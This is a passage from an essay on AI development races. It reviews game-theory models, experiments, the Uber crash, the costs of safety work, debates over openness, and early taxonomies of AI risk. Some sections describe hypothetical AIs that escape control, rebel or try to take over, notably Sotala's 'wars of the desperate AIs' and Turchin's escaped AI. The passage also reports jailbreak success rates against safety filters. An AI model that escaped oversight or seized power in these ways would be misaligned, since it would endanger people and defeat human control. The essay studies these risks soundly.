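| **Test** | 5 | 0 |
| **Skip** | 7 | 3.5 |

Without a fine, both teams skip testing. A regulator could change this by fining any team that skips. If the fine is between 2 and 3.5, each team will test only if it expects its rival to test, so the teams need to trust each other. If the fine is above 3.5, each team will test whatever it expects its rival to do, and they no longer need that trust.

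Customers could have the same effect if they paid a similar amount to every team that tested, including one that finished second. But if they buy only from the winner and pay it a bonus for having tested, the bonus has to exceed 4 before a team will test alongside a rival that also tests. No bonus makes testing worthwhile against a rival that skips it, because the team that tests never wins. Customers who care a great deal about safety may therefore do little to protect it in a winner-takes-all market.

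Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They expected all three pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and developers and regulators may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A court also cannot make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

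### How much a small delay matters

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race with many rounds. A careless developer works *f* times as fast as a careful one and saves the cost of precautions, but has probability *r* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers earn a small benefit each round and a large prize for finishing first. They tend to copy whoever is earning most, so profitable behaviour spreads.

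When the finish is close, the prize outweighs everything else. Two careful developers share it. Two careless ones also share it, and they earn it *f* times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Two careful developers therefore do better than two careless ones if

r > 1 − 1/f

But a careless developer always beats a careful one and takes the whole prize. Against one rival of each kind, it would win one and a half prizes, while a careful developer would win only half of one. Because of this threefold advantage, careful behaviour spreads only if

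r > 1 − 1/(3f)

If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, fear of a setback is enough to make developers careful. Between the thresholds, developers are careless even though they would all be better off being careful, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, they gain more from speed than they lose through setbacks, so Han and colleagues concluded that regulation would do harm.

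Reducing the delay changes less than one might expect. If careless developers are only 1.1 times as fast, regulation is still useful between 9 and 70 percent, because a developer that loses narrowly loses as much as one that finishes far behind. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a small delay rarely matters when teams differ greatly in ability. If we know only that a precaution causes a 10 percent delay, we therefore can't tell much about how tempting it is to skip it unless we also know how close the race is.

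When the end of the race is far off, ordinary earnings matter more to developers than the prize for winning, and careful behaviour usually spreads on its own. Han and colleagues found that developers in this situation could even be too careful if setbacks were unlikely.

The model's measure of what is good for society counts only the developers' gains and losses. Its results for a short race stay the same if a setback also hurts the other racers. Because the model leaves out harm to bystanders, it does not show that a 30 percent chance of killing people outside the race is acceptable for the sake of faster innovation.

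### When safety gets cheaper

Safety researchers hope that developers will take more precautions once precautions are easier to take. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that this can go wrong. In their model, two states compete to use a risky technology first, and each gradually learns more about it. At any point a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster hurts both states, and both would rather lose the race than suffer one.

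In one example with fairly low enmity, the state that is behind may hold back if using its most powerful version carries more than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that risk to just below 17 percent, both states always use the most powerful version they have, and the total risk of disaster rises. Further improvements then reduce the total risk again.

A state slightly behind can be especially dangerous if it is very hostile to the leader, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety. In that case, the total risk falls if the state catches up. A state much further behind is more likely to give up.

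People take more risks when an activity becomes safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. Trager, Bova and colleagues explored it in a related model and released an interactive tool for it, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022). *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the tool, explains that companies may respond to a safety breakthrough by building more powerful systems and end up exactly as dangerous as before.

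A small change to the 2013 model gives the same result. Suppose a breakthrough gives the two teams that choose a safety level of 0.50 an extra 0.30 each without slowing them down. They cut their own precautions to 0.20, and total safety is still 0.50. If the breakthrough is worth 0.60, they drop their own precautions entirely, and safety rises to 0.60 because they have nothing left to cut. Halving how much every precaution slows a team works much better in this model, since it reduces what a team gains by skipping precautions.

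Breakthroughs therefore help most when developers are already as reckless as they can be, and small breakthroughs may achieve little when developers are moderately careful. Modeling Cooperation thought a breakthrough was highly unlikely to make matters worse in practice, because this happens in its model only under very restrictive assumptions.

Governments might instead subsidise the careful developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that this reliably improves safety only if those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

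*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that each company divides a budget between speed and safety. In its model, if more companies share the same total resources, they spend a larger fraction on speed. Giving each company more resources makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few companies, but more likely when there are many.

With enough competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, suggests this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while hurrying to build it.

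### People in simulated races

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests and follow them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. Pairs of participants raced each other for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a participant forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more right away, but they raised the chance of a setback for a participant who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

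The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference, and people's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to play unsafely after an opponent had done so. Participants also tended to play unsafely when they were behind, but this link was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not predicted either pattern, so both need a new test.

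Role-playing games allow more realistic decisions but give researchers less control. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and technology companies over several years of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of three people who had run 43 of these games between 2020 and 2024. Players running companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it a lower priority in private. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down.

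The game's designers set out to simulate a race, and its findings are the organisers' impressions rather than counts of what players did. The games and the experiment are evidence about how people respond to a tradeoff between speed and safety, but not about how large that tradeoff is for real developers.

### Uber's emergency brakes

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as an example of competitive pressure. In their account, engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

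The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the human operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, which can develop with or without competitors.

Uber had switched off the emergency brakes that Volvo built into the car. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that in Volvo's simulations with those brakes enabled, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 runs.

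Uber had also programmed its own system to wait for one second after it detected an emergency. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it recognised the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during the one-second wait. The system was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the crash, so after the wait it only began to slow down.

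Uber told the NTSB that it had added the wait because false alarms could have caused the car to make extreme manoeuvres for no reason. This was mainly a case of a precaution making the product worse, and partly a choice between two dangers, since a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

The tradeoff was also smaller than Uber's original design implied. After the crash, Uber allowed Volvo's automatic braking to work while its own system was driving, and let its system brake hard to soften an impact. The company also stopped testing on public roads for about nine months, so even a company that cared only about developing its system quickly would probably have done better to leave Volvo's braking enabled.

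### What current safety work costs

How much safety work slows today's AI developers down depends heavily on the kind of work. Training a model to follow instructions often improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* that competition to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. One example is Petri, an AI agent that tests other models for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour.

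This argument is convincing for faults that customers notice. A company loses sales if its model ignores instructions, but customers may never discover that a model behaves badly in rare situations.

Filters against misuse cost money and make the product slightly worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied AI systems that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In automated tests, these filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around the chatbot's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent. But they raised the computing power needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 percent, so a company with a fixed number of computers could serve about a fifth fewer requests. The chatbot also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests.

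A year later, Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a new design needed a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline filter and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. When filters use so little computing power and refuse so few ordinary requests, a company gains little by leaving them out.

Testing before a release takes time, and the most direct evidence of corner-cutting comes from this stage. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, but automated tests only look for problems that somebody has already thought of, and outside testers need time to find others.

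Companies also expect that they may have to respond to less careful rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its precautions against severe harm, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause suggests that OpenAI thinks at least some of its safeguards could put it at a disadvantage. It also resembles the response that Fernández Domingos and Han saw in their experiment, except that OpenAI committed to conditions in advance.

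Pausing development or having people check an AI system's research probably slows a developer most. OpenAI said that its pause in September 2026 had set it back, but it was arguing for limits on everyone at the time. I would give the 2011 argument most weight here, because a delay sets a developer back further as AI does more of the research. If a developer's models double in capability every year, a one-month pause leaves it about 6 percent behind where it would have been. If they double every three months, the same pause leaves it about 21 percent behind.

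## Does it help if rivals know more about each other?

OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals makes its precautions depend on what it believes about other companies. Fortune (2025) quoted critics of the clause, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". If OpenAI misjudged a competitor, it could weaken its safeguards for no reason. Better information would prevent that mistake, but in the 2013 race model it makes teams less careful.

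### Why ignorance was safer in 2013

A leader that can see its rival can adjust its precautions to the size of its lead, but a team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every possible gap. Lowering that level would change who wins only in a close race, but it would make the team's AI more dangerous in every race it won.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the average gap in capability is one third. Leaders who can see the gap therefore take one third of the possible precautions on average, while teams that know nothing take half.

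Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information", but they did not recommend secrecy in every case. They suggested encouraging teams to share more when enmity and μ are both low, which is the exception where private information can be worse than public information. When either is higher, they suggested encouraging teams to keep what they know secret.

In a footnote, they warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. This is a serious drawback, because their own remedies for a race included joint projects and agreements to hold back.

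### Sharing code, results and plans

Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, but likely to tighten the race later |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since society can prepare but rivals may race harder |
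| Safety methods | Good, unless sharing them reveals too much else |
| Goals and plans | Generally good, because this builds trust |

If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom's main worry was that the leader then couldn't pause without being overtaken. Suppose the last part of the safety work takes six months and can start only once the rest of the AI is finished. A leader who is a year ahead can do that work and still finish first, but one who is a month ahead would lose to a less careful developer. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

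In the 2013 model, publishing test results changes what teams know, while publishing code makes the teams more alike, which lowers μ. If two hostile teams already know each other's capabilities, halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. If they know nothing, the same change raises the risk from zero to 50 percent. Bostrom's concern about shared code could therefore be right even if the 2013 result about information is wrong. His concern about shared capability results has less independent support, because he cited the 2013 model for it.

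Bostrom also gave several arguments for openness. Secrecy prevents outsiders from improving an AI's safety as well as its performance. He thought safety work might gain more from outside help, because developers get much less feedback on whether their AI is safe than on whether it works, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself and, like other ways of sharing those benefits, could reduce the pressure to hurry.

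A developer that published freely at first and became secretive near the end, hoping to benefit from both, would give rivals little reason to relax. As Bostrom noted, a policy that the developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed about how much openness was best and that many people feared concentrating the power to create AGI.

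### How OpenAI became less open

When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding that December, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, was planning for less openness. In an email printed by Internal Tech Emails, he wrote that if AI improves very suddenly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build an unsafe AI. He still thought sharing everything was right for the time being.

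OpenAI (2024) published part of the exchange during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, who had answered "Yup". Sutskever's argument depends on someone having bad intentions, whereas in Bostrom's, a close race could leave the leader unable to pause even if every competitor meant well.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to what Bostrom recommended. But OpenAI had also promised, on an early mission page, not to keep information private "for private benefit". When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more, because both would lead OpenAI to withhold the same information.

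OpenAI has also changed its mind about some of its early caution. In 2019 it was nervous about releasing the trained parameters of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to release its systems step by step.

### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the 2013 model but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their race between two states, each state's chance of winning is

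1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 5, and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the 2013 model returns.

In 2013, two equally capable teams that knew they were level would take no precautions at all. With luck, a small cut of ε in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by only εm/4. Each gain is worth *se*, as before, and the cut costs the state ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

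s = 2/(em)

up to the maximum of 1. At full enmity, the two states choose a safety level of 0.10 when *m* is 20 and 0.40 when *m* is 5. When *m* is 2 or less, they choose total safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the 2013 paper that states that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own. They also agree that when enmity and decisiveness are both high, knowing each other's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. But when luck plays a larger part, they find that this knowledge makes the race safer. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability may gamble, and luck sometimes lets it win. If it knows it is far behind, it competes less. Closely matched states still compete, but cutting corners no longer gains them much.

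In the plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer until *m* reaches about 6. Above that, secrecy may reduce the risk very little. For the same values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether or not the teams can see each other's capabilities. Secrecy helps much more when μ is large, but the total risk is then lower.

The most robust result is that complete ignorance is safest, but it is also the least useful now. Developers constantly test their own models, so they can't avoid knowing the results and can choose only whether to reveal them to rivals.

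Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own precautions protect it less. With no information, full enmity and μ = 1, safety in the 2013 model falls from 0.50 to 0.25 if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

### What the missile gap shows

Secrecy helped create the mistaken American belief in a "missile gap". Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans took more risks because they thought they were behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure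 might have prevented the race.

The dates support only part of this argument. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Correcting a mistaken belief may therefore not stop a race that the belief helped to start.

The wartime fear of a German bomb followed a similar course. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take atomic weapons seriously, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". But the Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first bomb that July.

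Other cases favour secrecy. The Soviet Union revealed its ability by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States immediately gave its own delayed satellite programme a higher priority. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and built six bombs by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. The cases suggest that disclosure calms rivals that have overestimated a country and alarms those that have underestimated it. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

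### Seeing a rival stop

Agreements to slow down depend on each side responding to what the other does, and the 2013 model does not include such responses. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did too, but Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two companies in this position. Pushing AI further risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, while a company that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each can see immediately when the other stops, one can stop first and expect the other to follow, because beyond a certain level of risk the other will no longer want to continue alone. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain.

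Better monitoring doesn't always help. Each company would like its rival to stop first, and faster detection reduces what a company loses by waiting. When the companies only partly trust each other to act rationally, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent them from stopping immediately, while a larger improvement makes an immediate stop possible again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which companies can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. Each company can keep pace with safety research and threaten to race if the other pulls ahead. This arrangement is vulnerable because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices.

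Their formula gives the longest time companies can hide their progress from each other before such restraint fails. In an invented example, a year of racing multiplies a company's profits by 2.7, and a year of racing by its rival cuts them by about 60 percent. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing company, and companies discount future profits at 15 percent a year. If getting ahead of safety research brings a constant disaster risk of 10 percent a year, the companies can restrain each other as long as neither can hide its progress for more than about eleven and a half months. If the risk is 6 percent, the limit is about two and a half months. Below 5 percent, they race even if they can see each other's progress immediately, and above 50 percent, they can hold back however long progress stays hidden.

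In this model, secrecy does the most harm when companies think the danger is real but modest, because they are then tempted to cheat. The model assumes both companies agree on the size of the danger. If one thinks it is 2 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent, seeing each other's AI models won't be enough to restrain them.

Fernández Domingos and Han also recommended more transparency and monitoring after their racing experiment, along with credible commitments to safe development. But their players tended to copy unsafe moves, so simply showing developers what their rivals do could also spread unsafe practices.

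### Telling an inspector instead of a rival

Companies that agree to slow down need to know whether their rivals are keeping the agreement, but not exactly how close those rivals are, which is the knowledge that increases the risk in the 2013 model. Bostrom suggested in a note that a trusted neutral third party could monitor progress at different organisations and help them coordinate. It could confirm that everyone was within the agreed limit without publishing anyone's results or code.

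The leader may also have to share technology. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, considers a pact in which a state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly like this, since states without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. This kind of sharing can reduce the danger because the state that is behind has agreed to leave the race, whereas Bostrom feared that sharing code would increase the danger.

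AI disclosure rules already give officials some information that the public doesn't see. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send a state office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This gives officials some view of the hidden systems that make restraint difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's second model. But the law sets no common limit on capabilities, so the office cannot assure one company that another is observing such a limit.

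## Where early classifications of AI risk put races and competition

By 2018, researchers had modelled races between AI developers and proposed treaties to slow them down. Over the same years, other people, and sometimes the same ones, drew up general lists and diagrams of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of these had no heading for races, but they usually included competition as one cause of some other danger or mentioned it in passing.

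The gradual loss of human values through competitive selection had its own entry as early as 2002. Wars between AI systems, and races between the companies or countries building them, did not get their own entries until much later.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted threats to humanity's entire future by how that future would be lost. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a crunch, people survive but never reach a more advanced "posthuman" stage. In a shriek, they reach it, but in a form that realises very little of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly loses what people value.

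The first whimper on the list is "Our potential or even our core values are eroded by evolutionary development", an argument Bostrom expanded in 2004. He listed risks roughly in order of probability, so he thought this was the most likely whimper. He mentions Hanson's race to colonise space as a related scenario. The entry is partly about AI, because its appendix covers machine intelligences as well as uploads.

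Bostrom listed arms races among the bangs, under the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. He wrote that rivalry between states with this technology could escalate in two ways. If each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other does, the build-up never stops. If each side also gains by striking first, any crisis can start a war. He added that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it.

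His entry on nanotechnology accidents comes even closer to later arguments about racing. He thought careful engineers could make a fatal accident extremely unlikely, but that a military programme might not let them be so careful. States had, after all, kept large nuclear arsenals ready to launch at short notice, which made accidental war possible. A state could gain by making its own control systems risky, because that makes its threats more frightening.

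The entries on AI contain nothing like this. In Bostrom's classification, a badly programmed superintelligence can cause a bang or a shriek, and the programming error is a mistake about goals. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator. He did not suggest that programmers might make this mistake because they were rushing to beat a competitor. He did recommend an international security system that could prevent arms races, but he was thinking of nanotechnology and the evolutionary whimper.

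### How an AI becomes dangerous

The classifications of 2015 and 2016 were more specifically about AI, and mostly about how a machine might come to act against its makers' wishes. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed and classified remedies rather than dangers. Its three groups were action by society, such as regulation or a ban, external limits on what an AI can do, and limits built into the AI itself.

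Their introduction mentions that AI might outcompete people for jobs, but sets this aside to focus on AI that behaves in unintended ways. Competition between AI owners comes up later as a reason a remedy might not last. The owner of an AI that only answers questions may be tempted to let it act directly, as trading firms do with programs that buy and sell too fast for a person to approve each trade.

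In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asked how an AI became dangerous and when. His table has eight cells:

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | a | c | e | g |
| **After deployment** | b | d | f | h |

Yampolskiy's "environment" column covers the machine's physical surroundings and unusual origins, not competitive pressure. His examples include an AI extracted from an alien radio signal and a cosmic ray that flips the one bit keeping a system friendly. If a company skipped tests to beat a rival and released an AI with a faulty goal, the case would go in the "by mistake" column, along with faults that weren't caused by rushing.

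Yampolskiy's classification mentions competition only in scattered remarks. One is that an AI might kill people to stop them from developing competing AIs, and another is that a group of AIs might be dangerous even though each is safe alone. In his conclusions, he counted technological unemployment as a mild danger and wrote that "wars between AI may be extremely dangerous to humanity", citing Alexey Turchin. He never discussed a race between developers. He thought the most important danger was AI that someone made malevolent on purpose, which could happen without any competition.

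### A race in a fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, borrowed a method from nuclear safety engineering. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which appeared in a journal the following year, contains a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works back through everything that has to go wrong first. In theirs, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

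- Superintelligence can arise from an AI that improves itself.
- Somebody builds an AI capable of starting this process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

None of the branches below these conditions is a race, but competition appears twice in the explanation of failed attempts to make goals safe. Some researchers preferred to guide an AI's goals while it was improving, without first proving mathematically that it would be safe. Barrett and Baum noted that this could allow an earlier launch, which might be attractive "in the context of a race between competing AI projects". They also listed an adversary as one reason why an AI's goals might become unsafe, and gave "a competing ASI team" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) as an example. That team is interfering with someone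 else's AI. The diagram does not include the hurry that a competing team causes just by existing.

This omission could matter a good deal if someone put numbers on the tree, which Barrett and Baum did not do. Suppose a race raises the chance that containment fails from 40 to 60 percent, and the chance that attempts at safe goals fail from 30 to 60 percent, while the other four conditions stay as likely as before. Catastrophe requires all six conditions, so their probabilities multiply and the risk triples. An analyst could use these higher figures without recording that the race caused both increases.

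Barrett and Baum could have shown such a cause with the arrows they drew from five remedies to the parts of the tree that each one affects. One remedy, encouraging safety research, connects to 30 separate points, and a race could have connected to many of the same ones. But they used the arrows only for things people might do to reduce the risk, and said that their selection of remedies was incomplete. They also took from Sotala and Yampolskiy the warning that a review board could overlook a secret project, and added that one country's board might have no authority over research in another. The model therefore treats rival countries as weakening a remedy, but not as a source of danger.

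### Accidents on one list, misuse on another

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, was about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in specifying or training the system. For example, the designers might have given the system the wrong objective, or they might have the right one but be unable to check it often enough. This gave them five research problems, including how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when its objective doesn't mention vases.

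"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) does not include competition in its classification. It lists several related subjects that it leaves to others, such as privacy, fairness and policy, and races between developers are not among them. Amodei later called for the whole field to slow down, but in 2016 he and his co-authors were explaining what engineers could work on, and engineers can study how to keep a robot from knocking over a vase without knowing who else is building robots.

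*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, dealt with misuse and sorted it by whether an attacker threatens digital, physical or political security. A race in which developers cut corners does not fit any of these categories, because nobody in it intends harm.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) explicitly excludes "system-level threats", which arise when actors without bad intentions interact. Its examples include a race to the bottom on safety between competing groups and a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons act too fast. It describes these threats as real and urgent. This exclusion shows that a large group of researchers had recognised the danger, seen that it was not misuse, and named it a year before Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about structural risk.

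### A class for interacting agents

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), published in May 2018, is the first AI classification covered here with a class for competition. It sorts dangers by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the catastrophe. Earlier work by another author had divided human causes into "errors" and "terrors". Turchin and Denkenberger thought two more categories were needed. One was people who accept a small chance of disaster for their own profit, without considering how many others are doing the same. The other was the interaction of several agents, such as in an arms race, for which they cited Shulman.

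They explained the second addition as a Nash equilibrium that is bad for everyone. They wrote that such cases could be prevented by measures that affect the whole of society, "but not by regulation of any one agent". This includes much of what people later meant by structural risk, including why it needs a different kind of remedy.

But they left races between developers out of their main table. Its column for many agents lists unemployment caused by AI, an economy that grows without needing humans, robots replacing people, a cold war between two AIs, and an attack by an alien AI. The entry closest to corner-cutting, "Early adoption of untested AI solutions", is in the column for people who rationally take risks. They also class owners of large AI companies who prefer profit to safety as rational risk-takers. A company that cuts testing because a rival is close behind could therefore fit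 in either column.

Turchin and Denkenberger's most vivid account of a race is in a separate passage, about an AI that has escaped and is trying to take over. They guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI and would succeed at evenly spaced times over two years, which puts successive teams about a week apart. They also thought that the first team to launch would provoke its rivals to launch too, even if their systems weren't fully ready. The one-week gap depends mostly on the guess of even spacing. The lags in Bostrom's Cold War examples were all much longer than a week, although those races had only two competitors.

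Turchin and Denkenberger classified the Uber crash as human error by the safety driver, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe later used it as an example of competitive pressure. Turchin and Denkenberger accepted that accidents usually have causes at several levels, from weak regulation to careless operators, but thought most had one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate there. For the Uber crash, they recommended making the car better at recognising pedestrians. Someone who looks for one main contributor will rarely put an accident in the class for interacting agents, because a driver or programmer is nearly always closer to the event.

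### Release under pressure, and AIs that cannot wait

Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, also from 2018, builds each scenario from the answers to several questions instead of putting each danger in a single class. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes would be enough for disaster. Sotala (2018) set out the possibilities in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. There are five questions: how large an advantage the AI has, how capable it must be before it turns on people, where its capability comes from, how it becomes free to act, and whether there is one AI or several.

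Competition is one possible answer to the fourth question. An AI may escape, or its owners may release it voluntarily for "Economic or competitive reasons". The other reasons for releasing it are crime, ethical conviction, desperation and confidence that the AI is safe. An AI may also stay officially confined while nobody dares to ignore its advice. In this account, competition puts more pressure on people using a finished AI than on people hurrying to build one. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a forerunner of the chapter, Sotala (2016) had described how AI's growing share of the economy would strengthen the incentive both to develop AI and to hand control to it.

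The question about the number of AIs allows for another kind of race. In "The wars of the desperate AIs", many developers produce AIs with bad goals, and each AI suspects that another may be more capable. Suppose, using invented figures, that one of them has a 10 percent chance of succeeding if it rebels today. If it waits, its chance rises to 50 percent, but there is a 90 percent chance that another AI will act first and ruin its plan. Waiting therefore gives it only a 5 percent chance of success, so it rebels now. This resembles the race between human teams, but here the AIs are giving up preparation for speed. Their rebellions could kill millions of people even if they all fail.

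Sotala also described how such a disaster could weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to plan and coordinate, which could help a later AI cause something worse. Competition can appear at several points in such a scenario, but no single heading covers them all.

### Dafoe's agenda and Bostrom's vulnerabilities

Two texts from the second half of 2018 come closest to treating competition as a danger of its own. Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, published in August, groups a long list of research questions under the technical landscape, the politics of AI and ideal governance. Near the beginning, Dafoe listed an AI race that sacrifices safety and other values among the main risks. He also counted "systematic value erosion from competition" as a source of extreme risk. The politics section includes questions about how to model a race and how to avoid or end one.

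The agenda therefore named both races between developers and the loss of values as AI risks six months before the article on structural risk. Dafoe was organising questions for researchers, though the agenda looks like an earlier stage of the article's idea because he also co-wrote the article. His list of risks mixes causes, such as a race, with results, such as inequality, and he did not argue that the categories of accidents and misuse leave out risks from competition.

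Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated in 2018 and published the next year, sorts dangers by incentives. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In a type 1 vulnerability, the technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people are enough to cause devastation. Type 2 vulnerabilities don't require malicious people. In type 2a, a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it, as they might if a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker. In type 2b, many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the total is devastating, as in a much worse version of global warming.

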